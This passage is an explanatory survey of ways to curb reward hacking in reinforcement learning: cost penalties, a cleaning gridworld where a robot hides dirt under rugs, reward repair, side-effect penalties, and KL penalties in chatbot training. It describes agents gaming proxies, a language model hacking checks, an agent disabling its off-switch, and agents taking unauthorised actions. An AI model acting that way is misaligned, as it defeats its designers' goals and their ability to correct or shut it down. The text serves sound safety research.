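The simplest choice is to fix λ before training. In the boat race, the designer could calculate the right value because both returns were known. Usually the returns aren't known, and *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) notes that there is little intuition to guide the choice of λ by hand.

The alternative is to adjust λ as training goes on. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the measured cost with the limit:

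λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − b))

where η is a small step size. Suppose that the limit is 2 uses of the exploit per episode, the agent averages 7, and η is 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.5. It falls again once the agent averages fewer than 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ a learned price of violation, and *IR³* compares it to a thermostat.

The penalty weight λ can overshoot. Its update rule adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost has fallen below the limit, by which time λ may be much too high. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the exploit returns. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates λ more slowly than the policy to give the policy time to respond, but the agent can break the limit in the meantime. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a method from control engineering to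 make λ respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated total.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary adjusted λ, even after considerable tuning. A limit of 0 is also a problem, because the measured cost is never below the limit, so λ can never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit on a set of simulated robot tasks from 25, the value used in earlier work, to 0. The methods with an adjusted λ then failed to earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

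*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead builds the limit into each update, keeping the new policy close to the old one and approximately within the limit. But the limit still applies to an average. *Saute RL* recorded costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. The control-engineering version of λ lowered the mean cost but not the cost of the worst episodes. Its mean was 13.7, and one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, compared with 19.9 and 68 for an agent with no constraint.

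A hard cap applies to every episode. The designer can enforce it by removing the forbidden action when the allowance runs out, or by ending the episode. *Saute RL* lets the agent observe its remaining allowance and replaces its reward with a penalty once the allowance is used up. On the car task, the mean cost was 0.22 and at least 99 percent of episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged a cost of about 22 or more. The car's mean task score was 2.81, against 2.96 without any constraint.

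When training language models, designers can cancel the reward for any attempt that uses a listed exploit. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A specification states what a program's output must satisfy, and an empty one always passes the verifier. Without a safeguard, it would earn 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for compiling and 0.30 for passing, or 0.50 in total. A serious attempt that compiled but failed the verifier would earn only 0.20. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 0 to empty specifications and to any attempt that altered the program or made the verifier assume what it should prove. They did not train a model without these safeguards, so the safeguards' separate effect is unknown.

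### The cleaning gridworld

Hilda Adwubi Osei worked through the whole method on a small scale in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The environment is a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. A cleaning robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt beneath it. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot must carry to the bin before it can pick up another. Each episode lasts 40 steps.

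The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Of the 25 cells, one is the bin, which doesn't count, and four start dirty, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true objective gives 1 for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin. The robot can therefore exploit the sensor by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it.

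Before training any agent, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered dirt and the other took it to the bin. Their average sensor readings were almost the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

The cost signal charges 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 at the last step if it is still carrying some. The training reward at each step is

change in sensor reading + shaping − 2 × cost

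The shaping is potential-based and guides the robot towards the dirt and the bin. Leaving the shaping aside, Osei proved that in any episode the totals satisfy

proxy = true + cost

where proxy means the total change in the sensor reading. The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode:

| What happens to the unit | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
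| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy column equals the sum of the other two. The robot can carry only one unit, so the final charge of 1 covers anything it might still be holding. Adding the rows for the four units gives the identity. Osei's proof omits the last row, which adds nothing to any total.

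If a designer caps the cost at K in every episode, the true reward is always at least the proxy reward minus K, not just on average. Osei proposes enforcing the cap by removing actions or ending the episode early, but did not test this. Removing the rug action would be enough to guarantee K = 1, because the only cost left would be one undelivered unit. But that would fix the environment, so the robot would no longer need a penalty for covering dirt. Ending an episode early could leave the robot holding undelivered dirt.

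The identity also weakens the claim that the method works without access to the true objective. Anyone who can measure the proxy and the cost can calculate the true reward by subtracting the cost from the proxy. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the training reward would total exactly the true reward, apart from the shaping. The agent never receives the true reward as a separate number, but it receives the same information through the proxy and the cost.

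### What the penalty achieved

Osei trained one agent on the shaped sensor reward alone and another with the penalty added. Both finished with a sensor reading of 23. The agent without the penalty covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing, for a true reward of 0. The agent with the penalty covered none and delivered two of a possible four units.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A final reading of 23 means a gain of 3, but in the check of the identity the unpenalised agent has a proxy total of 2. The penalised agent has a proxy total of 3, a true total of 2 and a cost of 1. Since this agent covered nothing, the cost must come from a unit it was still carrying at the end. Osei nevertheless describes its final policy as free of both exploits. The agent may have run out of time on its way to the bin, but by the paper's own measure it had picked up dirt without delivering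 it.

The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Osei's remedy also included 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. When an earlier version of the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent, even though the penalty stayed in place.

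The penalty and the demonstrations probably had different effects. Covering dirt raises the sensor reading by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent can learn from a single try that it loses by covering. The penalty could plausibly stop that exploit on its own. It does much less to teach the agent the long sequence of moves that ends at the bin, which the demonstrations supplied. Two further runs would separate the effects, one with the penalty and no demonstrations, and one with the demonstrations and λ = 0.

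Both agents also trained and finished on one fixed layout, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a room with the dirt elsewhere. Osei deliberately built the gap between sensor and objective and knew both ways to exploit it, which is why the cost signal could match the gap so exactly.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests the size of a penalty more broadly, using a language model that had already learned to hack in an earlier stage of training. The researchers subtracted a flat amount from the reward whenever a check detected a hack. As they increased the amount, the hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems from outside the training task, and from 14 to 3 percent on another. The model kept its ability to solve problems legitimately. Removing the hacks from the earlier training data was more effective, keeping the rate near zero throughout reinforcement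 learning.

### A late penalty is a small one

The identity in the cleaning gridworld adds up rewards without discounting, but the agent learns with γ = 0.95. This makes a large difference to the charge for undelivered dirt, which arrives only at the last step. The following is arithmetic from Osei's settings, not an experimental result. If the robot picks up dirt at the first step, it gains 1 at once. The charge of 2 comes 39 steps later and is worth

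2 × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 2 × 0.135 = 0.27

The robot is still 0.73 ahead. λ would have to exceed about 7.4 to remove the gain from an early pickup without delivery. At λ = 2, the penalty outweighs the gain only if the robot picks up the dirt within 13 steps of the end.

The robot's main reason to deliver is therefore its limited capacity, since it has to empty its load before it can earn another point by picking up more dirt. Once it takes the last unit it can reach, that reason disappears and only the small discounted penalty remains.

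In practice, the agent may value the charge differently, because it observes the grid, its own position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the number of steps left. It can't distinguish carrying dirt at step 2 from carrying it at step 38 if everything else is the same. It will tend to average the charge across the two cases, overestimating it early in the episode and underestimating it late.

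A designer can avoid the delay by subtracting 1 from the reward when the robot picks up dirt and adding it back on delivery. The reward is then 1 − 1 = 0 for the pickup and 1 for the delivery. For dirt that the robot vacuums, this is the true reward, given on delivery. Like the identity, this works because the designer can detect every delivery.

### When nobody has listed the exploit

The main objection to a cost signal is that the designer must know the exploit in advance. An agent that finds a third way to satisfy the sensor would not be penalised for it. The identity would also fail, because its proof depends on the table listing every possible outcome.

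One answer is to test for the flaw the exploits share. Huang and colleagues could ban empty specifications, but they couldn't list every weak one. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a model might specify only that the answer is at least as large as every number in it. This specification would accept 100 for a list whose largest number is 5. They therefore ran each program, replaced its correct outputs with wrong ones, and rewarded a specification for the share of wrong outputs it rejected. In one of their smaller models, removing this reward lowered the share rejected from 22.2 to 19.1 percent. The approach requires a way to produce wrong answers automatically, which few tasks outside programming allow.

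Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a more general method, Preference-Based Reward Repair. It learns the penalty from judgements of what the agent actually did. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, which may be quite poor. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
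2. Collect attempts by this agent and by the reference policy.
3. Ask a judge which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction g to the judgements and add it to the original proxy reward.

The repaired reward for a step from s to s′ by action a is

r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

When g is negative it does the work of −λ × cost, but the designer hasn't had to say where it should apply.

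The judgements alone don't determine g. Suppose a hack has a proxy return of 10, an attempt by the reference policy has 4, and the judge prefers the attempt. The program could add 7 to the attempt's return or subtract 7 from the hack's, and either change would put the attempt ahead by 1. A standard method for learning from preferences doesn't favour either change.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the quantity that the program minimises when it fits g. The first applies to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, and is proportional to the square of any correction to either attempt. The second applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and penalises only corrections to the preferred attempt, again by their square. In the example, raising the reference's reward by 7 adds a penalty proportional to 49, while lowering the hack's reward by 7 adds none. The program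 therefore lowers the hack's reward. Both penalties shrink as judgements accumulate, so a proxy that undervalues good behaviour can still be corrected later.

This choice affects what the agent tries next. One of their benchmarks is a grid with nine tomato plants to water and a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. The reference policy visits three of the plants. When the researchers left out the two extra terms, the program raised the reward for the reference's moves, and the agent copied them without exploring the other plants. When the program only lowers the reward for standing at the sprinkler, the rest of the proxy stays the same, and the agent moves on to the behaviour with the next-highest proxy reward. They show that, in a simple choice among n actions, this approach can find the best one with a single comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average.

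The other three benchmarks are simulations in which earlier researchers had found reward hacking. In one, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy omits their political cost, so the agent keeps strict rules even when few people are infected. In another, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. In the third, it controls self-driving cars joining a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed. The cars block the slip road, which stops other cars from joining and slowing the motorway traffic.

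Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic benchmarks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The method compares every attempt by the agent with every attempt by the reference policy, so the 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 attempts, 79 from each. After two rounds, reward repair did substantially better than every alternative on the tomato, insulin and pandemic benchmarks, and on traffic it matched a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. Its final agents beat the reference policy on all four benchmarks, and in nine repeated runs no alternative was significantly better at any point after the first round.

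The alternatives failed on the tomato grid. Learning the reward from scratch was still unstable after 1,800 comparisons. The judge had always preferred attempts that visited more tomatoes, so the program learned to reward every visit, and the agent stayed at one plant. Another method also corrected the proxy, but it compared the agent's attempts only with one another. Nearly all of them headed for the sprinkler, so the program learned to reward the plants on the way there but learned nothing about the rest of the grid.

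The method was tested only with judgements that a computer simulated from the true reward, so nobody knows how well people would do, or whether they would complete thousands of comparisons. Performance on the tomato grid declined when the simulated judge's accuracy on the same pairs was reduced from 90 to 75 percent. The method also failed there when the initial proxy was random. On the insulin task, the repaired reward kept working for about as much training as the researchers had used while repairing it, but much longer training made the patient's health worse again.

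Repair can also stop too early. If the agent beats the reference and the proxy also scores it higher, the program changes nothing, even if a better policy exists. The researchers prove that an agent whose policy has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference, but only if the judgements are error-free and cover every attempt that either policy might produce.

With reward repair, nobody has to predict an exploit, but someone must still recognise it when it happens. In the cleaning gridworld, a judge who saw only the sensor's picture of the room would rate a covered floor as highly as a clean one, so the correction would not discourage covering the floor with rugs.

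## Penalising side effects on the world

Cost signals and reward repair both depend on someone who can recognise an exploit. An impact penalty doesn't, because it makes no reference to the objective. It charges the agent for changing the world, whatever the change was for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward in this form:

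r′ = r − λ·d(s, z)

Here s is the state the agent's action produced, z is a baseline state, and d measures the difference between s and z. The designer has to choose z and d.

They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because many tasks need some irreversible change. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase and lose a little time, but an agent making an omelette must break eggs. A ban on making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large its reward. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

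### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock, and so has a reason to prevent them. Researchers call preventing such changes *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, their two more refined measures of difference led the agent to knock the dish off, because an eaten dish would have counted as a change.

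A second baseline is **inaction**, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the good effect of its own task. In another grid, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent receives a penalty at every step the vase stays intact. Suppose the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain. The agent loses 30 points if it leaves the vase in safety, but only 8 if it puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks within 4 steps. It keeps the 50 points either way.

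The **stepwise inaction** baseline removes this incentive. It is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in its last step only. The penalty then applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it, so breaking the vase afterwards doesn't reduce the total penalty.

Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalised. The usual correction is to simulate forward from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent taking no further action in either, and compare what happens. This requires a model of the environment.

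Even with such simulations, a stepwise penalty can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to leave the house for the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline now includes the breakage and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the door stays shut and the vase stays whole in that baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends this baseline, although the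 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise one.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own earlier action, but designers want only the first. The objective separates the two cases, but an impact penalty leaves it out, so neither baseline handles both in general.

Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline for judging harm. If the agent is driving on a winding road, pausing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty would compare spilling coffee in the car with that crash, so it would not count the spill as a side effect. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define it for that task.

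### Measuring the difference

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state x from a state s as

reach(s, x) = E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from s to x. The value is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The *unreachability* of the baseline is then 1 − reach(s, z). Its drawback is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred.

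**Relative reachability** compares what the agent can still reach with what it could have reached from the baseline, over every state:

d(s, z) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(reach(z, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Suppose that a small room has 10 possible states, that the agent can reach all of them at first, and that travel time doesn't count (γ = 1). Pushing a box into a corner makes 4 of the states unreachable. The measure is 4/10 = 0.4, so the push costs 0.4λ. If the agent instead pushes the box to the right, it loses access only to the exact arrangement it started from, and pays 0.1λ. If the route to the right costs 2 points more in extra steps, the agent prefers it once 0.3λ exceeds 2, which means any λ above about 6.7. With unreachability, both pushes cost λ, and no weight would make the agent take the longer route.

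When γ is below 1, the measure also counts delays in reaching states. If a state that was 3 steps away is now 5 steps away, its reachability at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.970 to 0.951. Averaged over the 10 states, this adds about 0.002 to the measure.

**Attainable utility preservation**, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary reward functions and let it learn Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get on the i-th of them after taking action a. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

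r′ = r − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 when the agent pauses, and 7 and 8 when it acts, their values change by 3 and 2. The penalty is λ times the total change, 5, divided by the total value when pausing, 16, or about 0.31λ. The auxiliary goals can be random because an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue many unrelated goals, such as breaking a machine, will probably also damage its ability to pursue the true objective once the designers have worked out what that is. In the paper's gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough.

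AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent can gain ability by making itself harder to correct. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it disables the switch, it can pursue every auxiliary goal better than if it had done nothing. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues point out, however, that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

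Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grids. In the first, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, and in the second, it runs into a person. In the third, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch. The fourth repeats the example of the rescued vase. In the fifth, the agent can needlessly stop a pallet that is on its way to someone. The penalised agents simulated nine steps ahead, except in the row marked otherwise.

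| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, no simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
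| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent without simulation failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. It has two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it pauses on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second. Pausing therefore appears to lose it only one step of activity. At the paper's γ of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on is worth 250 in total, but disabling the switch changes that value by only 1.

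Relative reachability fails two of the five tests here because of the baseline used and because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with the choices they made for AUP. The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this in part. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, both measures came close to 1 on the sushi, vase and box grids with a stepwise baseline. Unreachability scored 0 on the box grid with every baseline. However, the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and chose the best using a hidden performance score that a designer would not normally have.

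### Counting future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason why side effects matter. The designers may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent therefore receives a bonus for tasks that it could still do:

bonus(s) = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s. D is 1 when the episode ends and 1 − γ before then, and β sets the size of the bonus. Again ignoring travel time, in the room with 10 equally likely goals, an agent that ends with the box in the corner can reach 6 of them and earns 0.6β. With the box on the right, it can reach 9 and earns 0.9β. The 0.3β gap matches the 0.3λ gap under relative reachability.

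On its own, this bonus encourages interference. The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can call "food on the table" and "food eaten", and the food gets eaten unless the agent steps in. Both future tasks are possible while the food is on the table, but only the "food eaten" task is possible afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the food from being eaten unless the designer makes the "food eaten" task at least 100 times as likely as the other.

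The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, for instance by doing nothing, since the episode began. The first agent earns the bonus for a future task only once both could have completed it. In a deterministic environment, the value of task i becomes

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(z))

where z is the state that the second agent has reached. If the food is gone in z, the agent gains nothing by having saved it.

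This approach also allows an exact definition of interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero and only the bonus remains. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments no policy earns more than the baseline policy. At any given step, this is because the minimum can't exceed Vᵢ(z), and an agent that follows the baseline gets exactly Vᵢ(z). They leave random environments for later work.

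In their experiments, the bonus without a baseline led the agent to take the sushi in every episode, and the bonus with a baseline never did. Other experiments used puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against the walls to save time. Collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent rewarded for being able to return there lost no further reward by trapping boxes. It trapped both boxes in the smaller puzzle and all three in the larger one, as did an agent with no bonus. The agent with the future-task bonus trapped none in the smaller puzzle. Calculating that bonus exactly ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, where an agent using a neural-network approximation still trapped about one box per episode.

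None of these grids tests for offsetting, because the vase in this paper just stands in the agent's way. The paper shows that its bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments. In 2018, relative reachability with discounting and the same baseline made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, so the bonus could be expected to do the same.

### Larger worlds and the agent that stops moving

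Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The paper concluded that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks, in worlds with billions of states. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, which the agent can easily destroy on its way. A side-effect score, which the agent never sees, compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without it. Here the penalty is a plain average over N auxiliary goals:

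r′ = r − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

They used only one auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Training lasted about five million steps on most tasks, during which λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

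| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

They also tried a crude penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. In two of the three tasks without random changes, it led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. The starting-state baseline again failed when the world changed by itself. In the task where new cells appear at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

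The agents in this comparison faced the same worlds in testing as in training. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated new worlds for every episode, and agents trained with even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty. The higher reward on two tasks is unexpected, because a penalty cannot raise the best achievable score. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning as a shaping reward does.

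A third failure, *inaction*, occurs when the weight is too large. The SafeLife agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The cause is clear in the 2019 gridworlds, where reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. All the Qᵢ fall to 0, the penalty fraction equals 1, and finishing the task earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing. Changing the baseline does not help, because doing nothing incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline. The designer has to lower λ or raise the reward for the task.

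### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models now send email, edit files and book appointments, and they cause side effects often enough to measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong recipient. The rate reached 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous instructions. It also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed their tasks about equally often. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often caused harm while making progress on long tasks.

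Researchers measure such effects more often than they penalise them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, say that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations. Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool by whether it only reads, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. Sending an email is in the last group but adds only one message to the mailbox, so a penalty that counted changed records would be much too small. They also trained small models to avoid actions that an automatic check had marked as bad, but this worked no better than further training on good examples. The training lowered the probability of the bad actions directly, without reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward penalties.

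*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. This penalty targets a named kind of harm, so it is more like a cost signal than relative reachability.

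Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, come closer to a starting-state baseline. They planted bugs in solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and found that even strong models rewrote much more than necessary. On kinds of bug absent from training, reinforcement learning preserved the original code best, with little loss of general ability. Interference is not a problem here, because a program does not change while the model repairs it.

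*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the most direct descendant of AUP, applies its penalty when the agent is in use rather than during training. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from smaller language models. For each action available to the main agent, the method adds up how far each score differs from the corresponding score for a cautious baseline action, multiplies the total by λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's own rating. After each step, it raises λ if the action did harm and lowers it slightly if not.

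The test used text adventures whose choices carry ethical labels, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 as scorers, each scoring one aspect, such as honesty. In one game, the violation rate without the penalty was 21.5 percent and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 10 percent, violations fell to 10.9 percent and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5 percent, violations fell to 6.2 percent and the reward to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 that an agent received by always taking the baseline action.

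These games have no action that does nothing, so the researchers used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. To find it, they had another copy of Sonnet count the violations in each available action beforehand. A designer with such a judge could simply subtract its count from the rating, but the researchers did not compare the method with this simpler alternative on these games. The method also controls only the long-run average, and its inventors say it is less suited to rare catastrophes.

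### Which reward hacks an impact penalty would stop

Relative reachability without discounting would barely penalise the boat that circles among its reappearing targets. After each lap, the boat can still reach every state it could reach before, so the penalty would apply only to its collisions.

An agent that finishes the race as intended might be penalised more than one that circles. If crossing the line ends the episode, a 2019-style AUP penalty subtracts λ for doing so, as in the gridworlds. In the invented example from the first section, the race ends on its 60th step, so the penalty lowers the value of racing from 45.3 to about 45.3 − 0.55λ. Circling would still be worth almost 100, so the penalty would widen the gap in favour of the hack.

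The cleaning robot that covers dirt with rugs and the robot that cleans it up both make lasting changes. Suppose one unit of dirt can be on the floor, in the robot, in the bin or under a rug, and the robot can't lift a rug or put dirt back on the floor. We ignore the robot's position. Covering the dirt makes three of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75λ with a stepwise baseline and no discounting. Picking the dirt up makes two states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5λ, and emptying it into the bin makes one more unreachable, for another 0.25λ, so cleaning also gets a total penalty of 0.75λ. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. A high weight on "dirt in the bin" would separate the two policies, but the designer would then be writing part of the objective into the penalty.

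Side-effect penalties also miss hacks that only gather information. In CheatBench, the agent could open a file that contained the answer. Opening the file changes nothing, and the tool used to open it would count as read-only in Kovalenko and Redchych's scheme.

An impact penalty works best against hacks that destroy something or block correction, such as deleting records that would expose a failure or disabling an off-switch to keep collecting reward. Even against these hacks, it works only if the impact measure covers what the agent destroys and the reward for the hack does not exceed the penalty.

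Turner and colleagues treat choosing a reward as a process with several rounds, in which designers see what the agent does and then revise the reward. They meant the penalty on lost options to help keep the next round possible, rather than to correct the reward itself. The boat in the lagoon wasted a race, but its designers can change the reward and start again. If a badly chosen reward leads a factory robot to break an expensive machine, correcting the reward later won't repair the damage.

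## Penalising departure from a trusted policy

Unlike an impact penalty, a penalty for departing from a reference policy can discourage an agent from opening a file that contains the answer, as long as the reference policy seldom opens such files.

### The KL penalty in chatbot training

This penalty is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its score is the proxy reward. The reference policy is usually the language model just before reinforcement learning starts, after it has learned to imitate example answers.

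The penalty is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer a, for a prompt s:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

Suppose the reference gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If training changes both to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. The trained policy maximises its average proxy reward minus λ times its average divergence.

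*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the exact solution to this problem. The best policy produces output x with probability

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where r is the proxy reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a hack scores 2 points more than an honest answer, and that the reference produces it a thousandth as often. At λ = 0.5, the extra points multiply the hack's relative frequency by e⁴, or about 55, so it remains much rarer than the honest answer. At λ = 0.2 they multiply it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the hack becomes 22 times as common as the honest answer. If the reference produces both equally often, the proxy alone decides between them at any λ.

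### How far a policy can safely move

Early experiments left it unclear whether the penalty was any better than stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used those as proxies. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score closely followed

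R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to its starting value at about 55.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. In the runs where they varied the penalty, it made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping early would have done. At any given distance from that point, it raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

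The rise and fall also appear in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the divergence as a budget and examines how large it should be for a given number of human comparisons. That number matters a great deal, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

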